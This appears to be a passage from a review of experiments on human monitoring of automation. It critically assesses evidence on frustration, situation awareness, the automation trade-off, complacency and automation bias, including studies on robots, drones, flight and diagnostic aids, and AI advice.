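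The only thing in the design that made Alice's behaviour unexplained was the players' belief that it came from an AI. The researchers did not record where people looked, test their situation awareness or measure how closely they monitored her. The study therefore shows that people with a supposed AI teammate can have higher arousal and perform worse, but it does not show tunnel vision, lost situation awareness or complacency. Complacency looks particularly unlikely because the players kept pressing their own controls more.

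### Robots on a slow screen

*On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) measured frustration caused by screen delays. Twenty students each directed simulated robots to push objects to a goal six times, each time with a different delay, ranging from unnoticeable to 2.5 seconds. They rated their frustration significantly higher at delays of a second or more than with no noticeable delay. At 2.5 seconds, 11 of the 20 said they had reached the limit of their frustration, and two people cut sessions short at the longest delays.

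The students then worked in pairs, with each partner's screen updating every 0.25 or 2.25 seconds. When both screens were slow, frustration was highest, and the pairs found the situation more unstable and complex and trusted the system less. Frustration and poor awareness therefore rose together, but the missing information is enough to explain both, since anyone who sees the robots only every couple of seconds will know less about them, however calm they are. The operators also rated their own awareness, and someone frustrated by a jerky picture may rate everything about the session badly.

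Here, too, the picture of the robots was late, but their behavior wasn't mysterious. Another experiment in the same paper tested the first link of the claim more directly by varying how much the screen showed about the robots' tasks and headings. Fourteen people worked with four versions of the display. They said they understood what the robots were doing, and why, much better when it showed more, but their frustration ratings didn't differ significantly (p = 0.88, so a difference this size would be common by chance alone). With 14 people and a four-point scale, the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but it doesn't support the idea that people get frustrated because they don't understand a machine.

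A second group of 14 used different ways of communicating with their human partner. Frustration was highest when they couldn't communicate at all and lowest when they could both talk and see each other's actions on screen. In this study, being unable to communicate with their partner seems to have frustrated people more than being unable to understand the robots.

### What one question about frustration can show

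Patel and colleagues measured frustration with the single frustration question in NASA's Task Load Index. Its standard wording covers insecurity, discouragement, irritation, stress and annoyance. A higher score means that one version of a task felt worse than another, but it doesn't show whether the person was irritated by the machine, worried about doing badly or discouraged by their own mistakes. Only irritation with the machine matches the claim.

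The total score is even less useful for detecting frustration. The simplest scoring method averages the six ratings, so a 30-point rise in frustration alone, on a 100-point scale, raises the total by only five points. The angry students in the first driving study had the same overall workload score as the calm ones, but they could still have been more frustrated.

People also rate their frustration after the task is over, so an operator who lost the robot may remember the whole mission as frustrating, even if they were content until it left. To show that frustration causes tunnel vision, a study has to find that the frustration came first. Comparison can affect the answers too. The students whose screens got slower from one round to the next all said the reverse order would have frustrated them more, while those whose screens got faster thought it would have been worse if the screens had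 got slower.

Heart rate is not a reliable sign of anger, although the Toulouse researchers relied on it in the robot studies. Maillant and colleagues tabulate 12 earlier papers that measured heart rate in angry people. Heart rate rose in six, fell in two and showed no clear change in four. In their own data, neither heart nor breathing measures correlated significantly with how people said they felt.

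We lack an experiment in which the machine causes the frustration and the researchers measure it together with attention and awareness. *Happiness and high reliability develop affective trust in in-vehicle agents* comes fairly close. It put 48 students in a simulated car that drove itself some of the time and examined how the driver's emotion and the reliability of a robot assistant affected trust, workload and awareness. But it treated emotion and reliability as separate influences, so it doesn't show whether an unreliable assistant produces the emotion.

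Asking operators how they feel at the moment a robot drives off would show the order of events. But it would also interrupt them, and the GHOST and ground-robot experiments suggest that an interruption may be enough to break tunnel vision. Jeon and colleagues faced a similar trade-off and asked no questions during the drive because they feared distracting people from their anger.

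## Experiments on situation awareness when a machine does the work

In the anger experiments, researchers changed how people felt and then tested how well they kept track of the road. In a larger group of experiments, researchers instead take work away from people to test whether being out of the loop is enough to make them lose track of a situation.

People working with automation can lose awareness of the world or of the machine. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 that nearly crashed into the Pacific. The autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine, so the crew didn't notice the problem until the autopilot could no longer compensate. They had lost awareness of the world, in this case the state of their own aircraft. In 1992 an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, possibly because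 the crew meant to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees and the autopilot treated the entry as a descent rate of 3,300 feet a minute. If so, they had lost awareness of the machine, because they didn't know which mode it was in. Endsley listed both problems in a talk in 2000, but most of the experiments test only one of them.

### How researchers measure awareness

One common method is the simulator freeze mentioned earlier. The experimenter stops the simulation at an unexpected moment, blanks the screens, asks people about the situation, and compares their answers with the computer's record. In Endsley's version, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the questions cover perception, understanding and prediction. An air traffic controller might have to give the altitude of one flight relative to another, say whether the two are in conflict, and predict which aircraft will leave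 the sector next.

Another method is to ask questions while the task continues and the screens stay on, and to time the answers. These real-time probes don't require people to have memorised anything. A controller who knows where to find an altitude will answer faster than one who has lost track and has to search.

The third method is to ask people to rate their own awareness. A well-known questionnaire, the Situation Awareness Rating Technique, asks how much attention the situation demanded, how much attention the person had to give (the supply), and how well they understood what was happening. It combines the answers like this:

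`awareness = understanding – (demand – supply)`

Someone who rates all three at 4 gets a score of 4. If a machine then frustrates them and the situation feels more demanding, they might raise demand to 6 and leave the other two unchanged. Their score falls to 2, though they understand just as much as before. Researchers using this questionnaire could therefore conclude that frustration lowers awareness when it only made the work feel harder.

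The methods can disagree because they measure different things. A controller who never memorises altitudes, because the screen always shows them, may do badly in a freeze and well on real-time probes. Someone who has missed an important event doesn't know they missed it, so they may rate their awareness highly and fail both tests. The questions can also change the awareness they measure. People who expect a freeze may start memorising the display, and a real-time probe about an aircraft's altitude draws attention to that aircraft.

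Some researchers instead infer awareness from what people do, such as whether a crew solves a problem the experimenter planted. This is easy to score, but it comes close to the mistake Dekker and Hollnagel criticised, because it treats the poor result itself as evidence of poor awareness.

### Taking over from a machine

Much of the later work builds on an experiment that Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris published in 1995. Participants made decisions in a navigation task with the help of an expert system, a program that recommends what to do. There were five levels of control:

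1. The person did the task alone.
2. The system gave advice and the person decided.
3. The system acted if the person agreed.
4. The system acted unless the person objected.
5. The system did everything.

When the system then failed and participants had to decide for themselves, those who had worked under full automation took the longest, while intermediate levels of automation slowed decisions less. People with more automation may have been slower because they understood the situation less well. When the task was frozen to ask them questions, they reported the basic facts (level 1 of situation awareness) about as well as the others but understood less of what those facts meant for the task (level 2).

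Endsley and Kiris thought people probably lost awareness because they were passively watching a solution instead of actively working on the problem. People who have to choose a route must compare the options, but people who watch a program choose can read the same numbers without comparing them. Endsley and Kiris did not examine frustration, and their explanation doesn't involve it. Awareness was also lower while the system was still working properly, so the failure can't have caused the loss.

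Kaber and Endsley later tested ten levels of automation. Thirty students watched coloured boxes move towards the centre of a screen and had to eliminate them before they arrived. More boxes appeared than anyone could deal with, so the students had to choose which to tackle. The levels differed in how the student and the computer divided the work of monitoring the screen, coming up with strategies, picking one and carrying it out. Each student did four ten-minute trials. In two of them, the computer handed the student full control for a minute at three random moments. In the other two, the screen froze three times so that the student could answer questions.

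Students got through the most boxes when they planned and the computer carried out the plan. They did worse when they and the computer developed strategies together. A fuller account of the experiment, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), adds that having the computer carry out the plan helped only in normal conditions. When the automation failed, students who had not been carrying out the work themselves recovered less well.

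Students had better awareness and lower workload when the computer chose between the options, so more automation doesn't always mean less awareness. Deciding takes attention, and students who don't have to decide may use that attention to look around. Thirty people is few for comparing ten levels of automation, so the exact ranking could easily change if the experiment were repeated.

The same thing seems to happen in cars. Martens, Stanton and colleagues (2014) reviewed experiments on adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving. Automation frees attention, so drivers using it could be more aware of their surroundings than drivers without it if they were motivated or told to look out for things. They became less aware if they turned to some other activity.

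### The higher the tree

If automation helps while it works but harms people's ability to take over, designers face a trade-off. Christopher Wickens calls it the lumberjack effect, because a taller tree falls harder. In *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (2021), a talk at NASA, he illustrates "degree of automation" with a system that helps pilots avoid other aircraft. At a low degree, the system displays all nearby traffic. At a higher degree, it displays only the most threatening aircraft. At a still higher degree, it offers the pilot a choice between climbing and turning left. At the highest degree, it orders a climb and may carry it out. The degree rises when the machine does more of a given job, and also when it moves from describing the situation to deciding and acting.

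The main evidence for the trade-off is a meta-analysis by Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, which pooled 18 experiments comparing different degrees of automation. As the degree of automation rose, routine performance improved and workload fell, but people had poorer situation awareness and coped worse when the automation failed. These harms were most likely once the machine went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do.

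Lost awareness is the proposed reason people respond worse to failures when more of the work is automated, but this is the weakest part of the evidence. In his talk, Wickens describes automation's effect on awareness as "weak (although significant)" and points out that a correlation doesn't show that lower awareness caused the poor response.

One experiment he describes suggests another explanation. Participants moved a simulated robotic arm towards a target using three camera views. Some steered by hand, some steered with an orange line on the screen to guide them, and some let an autopilot follow the line. After training, the guidance was correct for six trials. On the seventh, the system received wrong coordinates and the line led into a table. The warning that the arm was too near a hazard also failed. The autopilot group did best on the six normal trials and worst on the seventh.

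The autopilot group may have been less aware of where the arm was going. But they could have done worse even if all the groups had been equally aware, because an arm on autopilot hits the table if the person does nothing, while an arm steered by hand just stays still.

Another experiment in the talk is better evidence that awareness itself makes a difference. Forty-eight people with air traffic control experience used a program that advised them how to keep aircraft apart. Half of them also had a display showing the aircraft from the side, with their altitudes. After several blocks of perfect advice, the program recommended a manoeuvre that would bring an aircraft too close to a third one. The participants with the display dealt with this first failure much better, and they also did better on freeze questions. The display may have helped just by making the bad advice easier to spot, but that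 is a fairly direct way of improving awareness. However, the experiment didn't include failures at a lower degree of automation, so it can't show that a higher degree is worse.

The problem in the robotic-arm experiment was that a wrong line looked just like a right one. According to Wickens, people respond poorly to failures because they do not notice that something is wrong, do not understand it, or have lost their manual skills, but he does not list frustration as a cause.

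### Does the trade-off hold in a control room?

Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning, who study nuclear power plant operators, have made the sharpest criticism of the lumberjack effect. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they tested it with expert operators doing realistic tasks in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces the plant and its control room. The operators' performance, workload and awareness did not change with the degree of automation in the way the meta-analysis predicted.

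Jamieson and Skraaning had been moving towards this view for some time. *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling* (2018), a set of slides from one of their talks, is subtitled "Four Studies on the Road to Disillusionment". One graph shows how well nuclear crews understood the plant with and without a handheld device. The device's effect depended on the person's role in the crew, which a single figure for its effect on "operator awareness" would have hidden.

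In a response to the human factors researcher David Kaber, they argue more broadly that complex systems differ from simple ones in kind, not just in degree. The behaviour of a power plant emerges from many interacting parts, so they doubt that designers can predict it from experiments on simple tasks. They would rather study real work closely and base design principles on it. Most of the 18 pooled experiments tested people with little or no professional experience of the task.

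Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that Jamieson and Skraaning's simulator study had not tested their claim properly. They objected to the type of automation it used and to how it assessed situation awareness. They also noted that it did not measure routine performance, which is half of the trade-off. The study may have had too few participants to detect an effect, and the operators' own ratings fitted the lumberjack pattern.

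The complaint about routine performance is serious, because a study can't show that a trade-off is absent if it measures only one side. The complaint about the number of participants is also fair, though it applies to almost any study of licensed nuclear operators, who are scarce and busy. Still, if the effect is too small to show up in realistic work, designers have less reason to worry about it there. For now, the trade-off is well supported for simple tasks but uncertain for experts doing complex ones. Researchers have since turned to debating what should count as an automation failure.

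Neither side treats frustration as a cause, and nobody in this dispute has checked how expert operators in a realistic simulator felt when the automation failed. This matters for the claim because those operators are the most similar to the people in real accidents.

### A synthetic pilot in a drone crew

In the experiments described so far, the machine was a tool that one person supervised. Researchers at Arizona State University studied three-member crews in which the machine was supposed to be a colleague. The crews flew a simulated drone to photograph targets. The navigator sent the pilot information about each target, the pilot set the speed and altitude, and the photographer took the picture and told the others whether it was good. During the 40-minute missions, they communicated only by typed messages.

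In one experiment with three-person drone crews, a randomly chosen participant flew the drone in every crew, but the researchers told the other two members of some crews that their pilot was a synthetic agent. Those crews planned less than the others and photographed targets less efficiently. They also sent the pilot more suggestions. But they liked their pilot more and reported lower workload, so there is no sign that believing their pilot was a machine frustrated them.

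Another experiment used a synthetic pilot, a computer program based on a theory of human thinking. The researchers compared ten crews with this pilot, ten with an untrained human pilot and ten with a pilot from the research team who was highly skilled at coordinating. The crews with the skilled pilot did best. Overall, the crews with the program did about as well as those with an untrained human, though they were less efficient at each target.

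Members of all-human crews mostly offered information before anyone asked for it, while members of crews with the program mostly had to ask. The program could identify what it needed but not what its teammates needed, or when. Communication in these crews was also more rigid, repeating the same patterns of messages and silence, while communication in crews with an untrained human pilot was erratic. The skilled pilot's crews were in between, and the researchers think a mix of stability and flexibility worked best.

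The researchers tested team awareness by planting problems, which they called roadblocks, and scoring 1 if the crew overcame the problem and 0 if it did not. Crews with the program scored about the same as crews with an untrained human, and both scored lower than crews with the skilled pilot. A score of 0 doesn't distinguish between a crew in which nobody noticed the problem, one in which someone noticed but didn't tell the others, and one in which everyone knew but chose a bad solution.

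The National Academies also describe shared awareness, in which team members have the same understanding of what they all need to know. A crew could have good shared awareness of the target but no shared awareness of what its pilot was about to do.

The third experiment came closer to separating awareness of the world from awareness of the machine. A trained researcher played the synthetic pilot, and crews flew ten missions over two sessions a week or two apart. Sometimes a display gave wrong information, such as the wrong distance to the target, and sometimes the synthetic pilot behaved wrongly. As the missions went on, crews overcame more display failures but fewer pilot failures. They also did badly against a simulated cyber-attack in the last mission.

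Practice therefore seems to have made people better at spotting faulty information but worse at dealing with a faulty teammate. They may have come to trust the pilot, or stopped trying to understand it, which would be the "default" trust described earlier. Alternatively, the later failures may have been harder. The researchers report only total workload scores, so it isn't clear whether the failures frustrated the crews.

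### Chasing a target with erratic partners

Rodriguez (2023), in *"Good Enough" Agents*, asked people directly how annoyed they were with their machine partners. In an online game, each of the 104 participants worked with two AI agents to catch a fleeing target in a square arena two metres wide, over 20 rounds of 30 seconds. Half of the players had agents that were usually reliable, and the other half had erratic agents that kept heading for points some way from where they should have been going.

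At each step, an agent was either on course or off course, with fixed probabilities of switching between the two. The reliable agents had a 2 per cent chance of going off course and a 20 per cent chance of recovering, so over a long run such an agent is off course about 9 per cent of the time (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.20)). The erratic agents had a 30 per cent chance of going off course and a 10 per cent chance of recovering, so they are off course 75 per cent of the time (0.30 / (0.30 + 0.10)). They did not explain what they were doing.

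To measure awareness, the game froze in rounds 4, 10 and 16, and the players disappeared from the arena. Participants dragged icons to show where each player had been and which way it was heading. Rodriguez scored each answer from 0 to 1 with two formulas, which in words are:

`position score = 1 – (distance from true position / 2.83)`

`direction score = (cosine of the angle between answer and truth + 1) / 2`

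The 2.83 is the length of the arena's diagonal in metres, which is the largest possible error. The direction score is 1 for a perfect answer and 0 for the exact opposite.

| | Reliable agents | Erratic agents |
|---|---|---|
| Share of time off course | 10% | 75% |
| Average spell off course | 1 second | 2 seconds |
| Captures per round, whole team | 3.5 | 3.87 |
| Captures per round, human player | 1.45 | 1.38 |
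| Awareness of the target's direction, first freeze | 0.594 | 0.469 |

The teams with erratic agents caught the target more often. One agent normally chased the target directly, but when erratic, it wandered, which made it cover more of the arena and cut the target off. Participants' own captures hardly changed.

The groups' awareness differed significantly only for the target's direction at the first freeze. Rodriguez suggests that people with erratic partners watched them more closely and lost track of the target, which would be much like tunnel vision. But both groups scored close to 0.5, the average for random guessing, and with so many questions, one significant result could easily be chance. The gap also seemed to close in later freezes, though that trend was not significant.

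The groups did not differ in their awareness of where the agents were and which way they were going, but the position score could miss a modest difference. If the players were spread evenly over the arena, someone who put every icon in the middle would still score about 0.73. The questions during the freezes covered only positions and directions, so they could not show whether anyone knew an agent was malfunctioning.

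Participants also rated how "discouraged, stressed, and annoyed" they were while playing with the team. Neither these ratings nor trust differed significantly between the groups or over time. People may not have noticed that the agents were erratic, since a two-second detour in a fast game looks much like an ordinary swerve. They also had little reason to be frustrated, because the detours helped the team to win. We can infer little from this result about how people would react if a machine's odd behaviour blocked their goals, but it suggests that odd behaviour alone is not enough to annoy them.

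Rodriguez also found that players with better awareness caught more targets, and that players more inclined to leave automation unchecked had worse awareness. These links come from the best-fitting of 46 statistical models, so they are better treated as hypotheses to test in a new experiment.

### Blaming the wrong adviser

When several machines are involved, a person may know that something has gone wrong but not which machine caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026), in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*, studied this with 26 video game players who commanded five aircraft in a simulated naval battle. One AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to send to defend the player's carrier, and another how many to send to attack the enemy's. In each of six games, players made a decision every minute for up to seven minutes, with 30 seconds to make each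 one. The screen showed a running score, but the effects of a decision often appeared only several steps later.

The defensive adviser was the bigger problem. It tended to recommend sending out several defenders at once as soon as the enemy arrived, but players scored best when they sent them late and a few at a time. The timing of attacks mattered less. Yet players who had attacked early often switched to attacking late after a bad game, even when they kept the same defensive strategy. They were much less likely to switch after a good game. Parakh and Feigh conclude that players blamed the wrong part of the system because the delay made it hard to tell which decisions had led to the bad result.

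Players could see the aircraft, their health and the score throughout. They seem to have lacked level 2 awareness of the machines, meaning an understanding of each adviser's part in the result. Freezing the game to ask players where the aircraft were would not have detected this.

The evidence that players blamed the wrong adviser is indirect, though. Parakh and Feigh suggest that players put their losses down to weak defence and held back the attack to keep aircraft in reserve. If so, players had correctly identified defence as the problem but chosen a poor remedy. After each game, the researchers also asked players how much they trusted each adviser and whether it had made bad suggestions, but analysed only what players did. The standard for a correct decision is also uncertain, because it comes partly from games that the AI played without a person, and a player who departed from the AI's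 choices soon faced a different battle.

Half the players saw how confident each adviser was in its recommendation, but none saw the reasons for it. At the end of the session, players rated how mentally demanding their decisions had been. The researchers didn't ask about frustration, so the data don't show whether a player changed the attack out of annoyance with the attacking adviser or because they had calmly misread the battle.

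## Experiments on complacency

People can fail to notice when a machine makes a mistake. To study this, researchers give someone a machine that handles most faults by itself, arrange for it to miss some, and count how many of those the person catches.

### A machine that misses faults

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) reported the first experiment to show the effect. Forty people used a simple flight simulator on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. Most did three jobs at once, keeping a drifting marker on target by hand, managing the fuel and watching for engine faults. Automation caught either about 88 per cent of the faults or just over half, and participants had to catch the rest. For some people the automation's detection rate stayed the same throughout, and for others it switched between the two levels every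 ten minutes.

People caught 33 per cent of the faults their machine missed when its reliability was constant, and 82 per cent when its reliability varied. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes, by which time the varying machine had performed both well and badly.

To see what those rates mean, suppose 100 faults occur. Averaged over its two settings, the machine catches about 70 of them.

| Out of 100 faults | Constant reliability | Varying reliability |
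|---|---|---|
| Machine catches | 70 | 70 |
| Person catches, out of the other 30 | 10 | 25 |
| Nobody catches | 20 | 5 |

The rates behind this table are pooled. The 33 per cent averages people whose machine was consistently good with people whose machine was consistently poor, so it may not be right for either group. If it holds for the consistently good machine, that machine misses 12 faults in 100, its user catches four of them, and eight get past both. With the varying machine, five get past both, which is slightly better, but the user has to catch 25 faults instead of four. The result is therefore weak support for making machines less reliable on purpose.

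When people only had to watch for faults, they caught nearly all of those the automation missed, whether or not its reliability varied. They could evidently recognise a fault when they looked. This supports the theory that complacency comes from other tasks competing for attention, since trust in the machine did not visibly impair monitoring when people had nothing else to do.

*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) cites a review showing that people follow wrong automated advice even when they have only one task, such as reading a heart trace or looking for cancer on a scan. This may depend on how much work it takes to check the advice. A person can see at a glance whether a gauge is out of range, but a doctor has to read a scan to check a program's reading of it.

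### The first failure

Even the more reliable machine in the 1993 experiments missed about one fault in eight. Real systems usually fail much less often, so an operator may work for months before the first failure. People tend to handle that failure worse than later ones, when they have learned to expect trouble. Researchers call this the first-failure effect.

In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), the automation failed only once in a session. People were less likely to notice the failure if it came late in the session or if they had other tasks.

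De Waard and colleagues (1999), in *Driver Behavior in an Emergency Situation in the Automated Highway System*, put 20 people in a simulated car that controlled its own speed. The system then failed, and unless the driver took over, the car ended up ten centimetres behind the vehicle in front. Half the drivers took over. With so small a sample, the proportion of all drivers who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to three quarters. Some of those who didn't take over may have seen the gap closing and trusted the car to deal with it, which would be closer to automation bias than to a failure to look.

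The drivers had rated their effort and alertness lower when the car drove itself, and their heart rates were consistent with this. They seem to have been relaxed before the failure, not frustrated. The car began to behave oddly only when the drivers should already have been watching.

An automated adviser can fail by giving wrong advice or by giving none. *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) compared these two failures in a simulated process-control task where people diagnosed faults. The adviser gave correct advice for several trials, then disappeared for one group and gave a wrong answer to another. A control group worked without an adviser throughout.

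The adviser made people faster and more accurate and lowered their workload as long as it was right. People took longer and were somewhat less accurate when it disappeared, and their accuracy fell much further when it was wrong. A missing adviser is obvious, but wrong advice looks the same as right advice, as with the misleading line in the robotic-arm experiment.

This result casts some doubt on the claim about frustration. Losing an adviser without warning is more noticeable than receiving a plausible wrong answer, and probably more annoying. If frustration was what harmed performance, the people who lost their adviser should have done worst. But the researchers measured workload, not frustration, so nobody knows which group was more frustrated.

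### How often should people check?

In *Attention and complacency* (2000), Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected that missed faults don't prove complacency. A person can look at only one thing at a time, and a machine that seldom fails needs only an occasional look. Someone who checks it exactly as often as they should will still miss some faults.

A simple calculation shows how to find the right checking rate. Suppose someone checks a machine every T minutes, and each look costs c because it takes time from other work. The machine develops f faults a minute that it doesn't report, and each costs d for every minute it goes unnoticed. A fault that starts at a random moment waits on average half the interval before the next look, so:

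`cost per minute = c / T + f × d × T / 2`

The first part falls as the person checks less often, and the second part rises. The total is lowest when:

`T = √(2 × c / (f × d))`

If each check carries a penalty of 1 unit, an unnoticed fault carries a penalty of 2 units a minute, and one unreported fault occurs every 25 minutes on average, the best interval between checks is √(2 / (0.04 × 2)), or five minutes. If the machine becomes 100 times more reliable, the best interval grows to 50 minutes. Under these assumptions, someone who then checks only once every 50 minutes is doing the right thing, even though they look neglectful.

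How often a person should check an automated system depends heavily on how much harm a fault does and how fast. A fault in a self-driving car can kill somebody within seconds, so d is very large, and the rarity of the car's faults hardly justified the Tempe operator's long looks at a phone. Laboratory faults are mostly harmless and often disappear quickly. If a fault stays on the screen for ten seconds, a person who glances at the gauges every 30 seconds will catch one in three, which was the detection rate of the "complacent" group in 1993. That rate might be too low, or it might be sensible for someone who also has to steer a marker and manage fuel.

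*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculates the best checking pattern for a flight simulation with several tasks. The best pattern was the same however reliable the automation was. This disagrees with the formula above and with Moray and Inagaki's intuition that a reliable machine needs fewer checks, so the standard for checking evidently depends on which costs the researchers include.

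The modellers applied their standard to data from an earlier experiment and found that people with constant, highly reliable automation monitored less efficiently than others. But they became more efficient over time, and complacency should have made them worse. The modellers concluded that complacency didn't explain the poor monitoring. These people may have needed practice at dividing their attention between tasks.

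The objection doesn't change the 1993 result that people catch fewer faults when a machine's reliability is constant, but it weakens the usual explanation, that they trust the machine too much. People can also miss faults when they divide their attention reasonably, and a count of missed faults doesn't show which happened.

### Checking a diagnosis

The standard for adequate checking is easier to set when a person must verify specific advice. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) used a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. When something breaks, an automated aid names the fault. The readings that would confirm the diagnosis are hidden until the person clicks on them, and each then stays visible for ten seconds. The computer records which readings the person opens. Confirming most diagnoses takes two to four particular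 readings, so someone who accepts one of these diagnoses after opening only one of the required readings has checked too little.

In earlier studies with this kind of task, between 21 and 75 per cent of people followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of them hadn't opened all the readings they needed to check it. Among people who had, only a minority followed the wrong diagnosis. So most of this automation bias looks like complacency about checking, which fits Parasuraman and Manzey's argument that the two overlap.

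A minority still made errors after looking at all the information. According to Manzey and colleagues, some of these people discount the evidence against the machine, and others look at it without taking it in, like the pilots who looked at the wrong mode and did nothing. Jovchevski and colleagues call it "weak" automation bias when people follow a machine without consulting the contrary evidence, and "strong" automation bias when they follow it despite knowing about that evidence. They regard the first as a kind of negligence and the second as handing one's judgement over to the machine.

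Manzey and colleagues also expected people to check the aid less when it did more of the work, in line with the trade-off between automation and awareness. In their first experiment, with 56 engineering students, they found complacency and automation bias at every level of automation, but no sign that either increased with the level. In their second experiment, a failure of the aid changed people's reliance on it more than a run of correct diagnoses did.

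That suggests training people by letting them see the machine fail before they depend on it. In the earlier life-support studies, people who had never seen the aid fail were more inclined to accept its diagnoses without proper checks. Experience of the job is less reliable protection. In a simulated fire, 75 per cent of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist listed it for shutdown, compared with 25 per cent of those using a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues describe this experiment and mention a later one in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss problems the automation hadn't flagged.

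*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment with 27 radiologists in which the more experienced were better at resisting wrong advice. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, to build up confidence, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. On the mammograms with wrong suggestions, the least experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from about 80 per cent to about 20 per cent, and the most experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent. A real product that was wrong that often would probably lose its users' confidence, so the figures don't show how many errors to expect in a hospital.

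Personality may matter too. *Nothing Can Go Wrong* (Gawron, 2019) reviews an experiment in which 40 students completed the Complacency Potential Rating Scale, a questionnaire about attitudes to automation, and then monitored an automated system while doing two other tasks by hand. Students with high scores caught fewer failures, but they were also worse at one of the manual tasks, keeping a marker on target. If they had neglected the automated system because they trusted it, they should have had more attention for the marker. High scorers were also more prone to boredom and to everyday lapses such as missing road signs (correlations of 0.60 and 0.71), so the questionnaire may partly measure how easily people's attention wanders.

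### Do erratic machines make people complacent?

In the 1993 experiment, people whose machine varied in performance caught more than twice as large a share of its misses as people whose machine did not. This counts against the claim that puzzling machines make people complacent, which predicts that people would check the varying machine less. An operator who can't predict how well a machine will do has a good reason to monitor it.

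However, the machine in that experiment was unpredictable only in that it missed more faults at some times than at others. It never took an action that participants had to puzzle over, and it didn't stop them steering the marker or managing the fuel, so they had less reason to be frustrated than the people whose robot drove away. Parasuraman and colleagues related their findings to people's attitudes to automation, not to frustration. People with the erratic machine may have watched it closely because it irritated them, or because they had calmly learned that it needed watching.

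Learning alone might explain complacency. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* simulates it with a network that learns from repeated examples. In this type of explanation, which does not involve emotion, a person whose machine always deals with faults gets practice at doing nothing, and handing the task back from time to time restores the habit of responding.

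People sometimes keep using a machine without checking it, even after they have noticed its failures. Gawron describes experiments by Victor Riley in which people could choose whether to let automation sort characters into letters and numbers while they kept a marker on target. Students were no less likely to use the automation after it had failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using it the whole time it was failing.

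This is the best laboratory hint of the "default" trust described earlier, in which people stop trying to understand a machine and let it run. But the task was trivial, and the pilots may have accepted a few wrong letters in order to have one less thing to do.

Many people rely on automation too little. Jovchevski and colleagues point to research on "algorithm aversion", in which people who have seen an algorithm make mistakes avoid it afterwards, even when it does better than a person. Parasuraman and Riley had earlier called this neglect "disuse", to distinguish it from "misuse", which is relying on automation too much. The angry taxi drivers did something similar when they switched off the automation.

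### Drones that label their own targets

Newer experiments use machines that make more of their own choices. In *Teammates Instead of Tools*, the 2022 drone study mentioned at the start, 41 people each worked with four simulated drones that photographed soldiers along several routes. Each person flew four five-minute missions, one at each level of autonomy:

- **Manual.** The drones found the targets, and the person labelled each one as friend, enemy or neutral.
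- **Advice.** The drones suggested a label, and the person chose one.
- **Consent.** The drones filled in a label, and the person confirmed or changed it.
- **Veto.** The drones labelled the targets and filed them as solved, and the person could go back and change them.

The drones missed two targets in every mission. They also mislabeled two of the targets they found, except at the manual level. The researchers had told people to expect errors about one time in ten.

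| Average result | Manual | Advice | Consent | Veto |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Targets correctly identified | 84.3% | 85.0% | 89.1% | 88.5% |
| Distress score | 10.1 | 10.6 | 7.4 | 8.0 |
| Workload, out of 100 | 61.2 | 60.8 | 54.0 | 52.6 |

At the veto level, people left the most wrong labels uncorrected and found the fewest of the targets the drones had missed. Yet their overall accuracy was almost the same as at the consent level, because the drones were right most of the time. Without any human action, the drones would have scored roughly 84 per cent in a veto mission. People raised that by four or five points, which amounts to correcting about one of the drones' four mistakes per mission.

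Whether this was complacency depends on how often they should have checked. To be sure of finding both wrong labels, a person had to look at about 24 pictures in five minutes, or one every 12 or 13 seconds, while also watching four live camera feeds for missed targets, so skipping some pictures may have been sensible. But people at the consent level had to open every target and still reported about the same workload, so the checking can't have been very burdensome.

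The researchers also excluded six people whose trust ratings or numbers of manual photographs were far from the average, which may have removed some of the most and least complacent participants.

The drones' errors came without explanation, but they probably didn't frustrate anyone much, because a wrong label is easy to miss and doesn't stop anyone from working. The researchers recorded distress and total workload, but not frustration separately. Some people objected to the arrangement itself. One wrote, "I did not like not having any control and just reviewing." These people may have checked less because they resented having so little to do, but the published results don't link the comments to the number of errors people caught.

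### Wrong answers from language models

Language models give fluent advice on almost anything, and a wrong answer reads much like a right one. Researchers can plant errors in that advice and count how many people accept them. These experiments mostly measure automation bias, because they record whether people followed the advice and not how carefully they checked it.

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking — Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people reasoning problems and an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong by design. Across 1,372 people and more than 9,500 trials, participants accepted the assistant's faulty reasoning 73 per cent of the time and overruled it 20 per cent, according to *"Cognitive surrender" leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. People who trusted AI more or enjoyed thinking less accepted faulty reasoning more often. Time pressure generally lowered accuracy,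 but the assistant's errors lowered it with or without time pressure.

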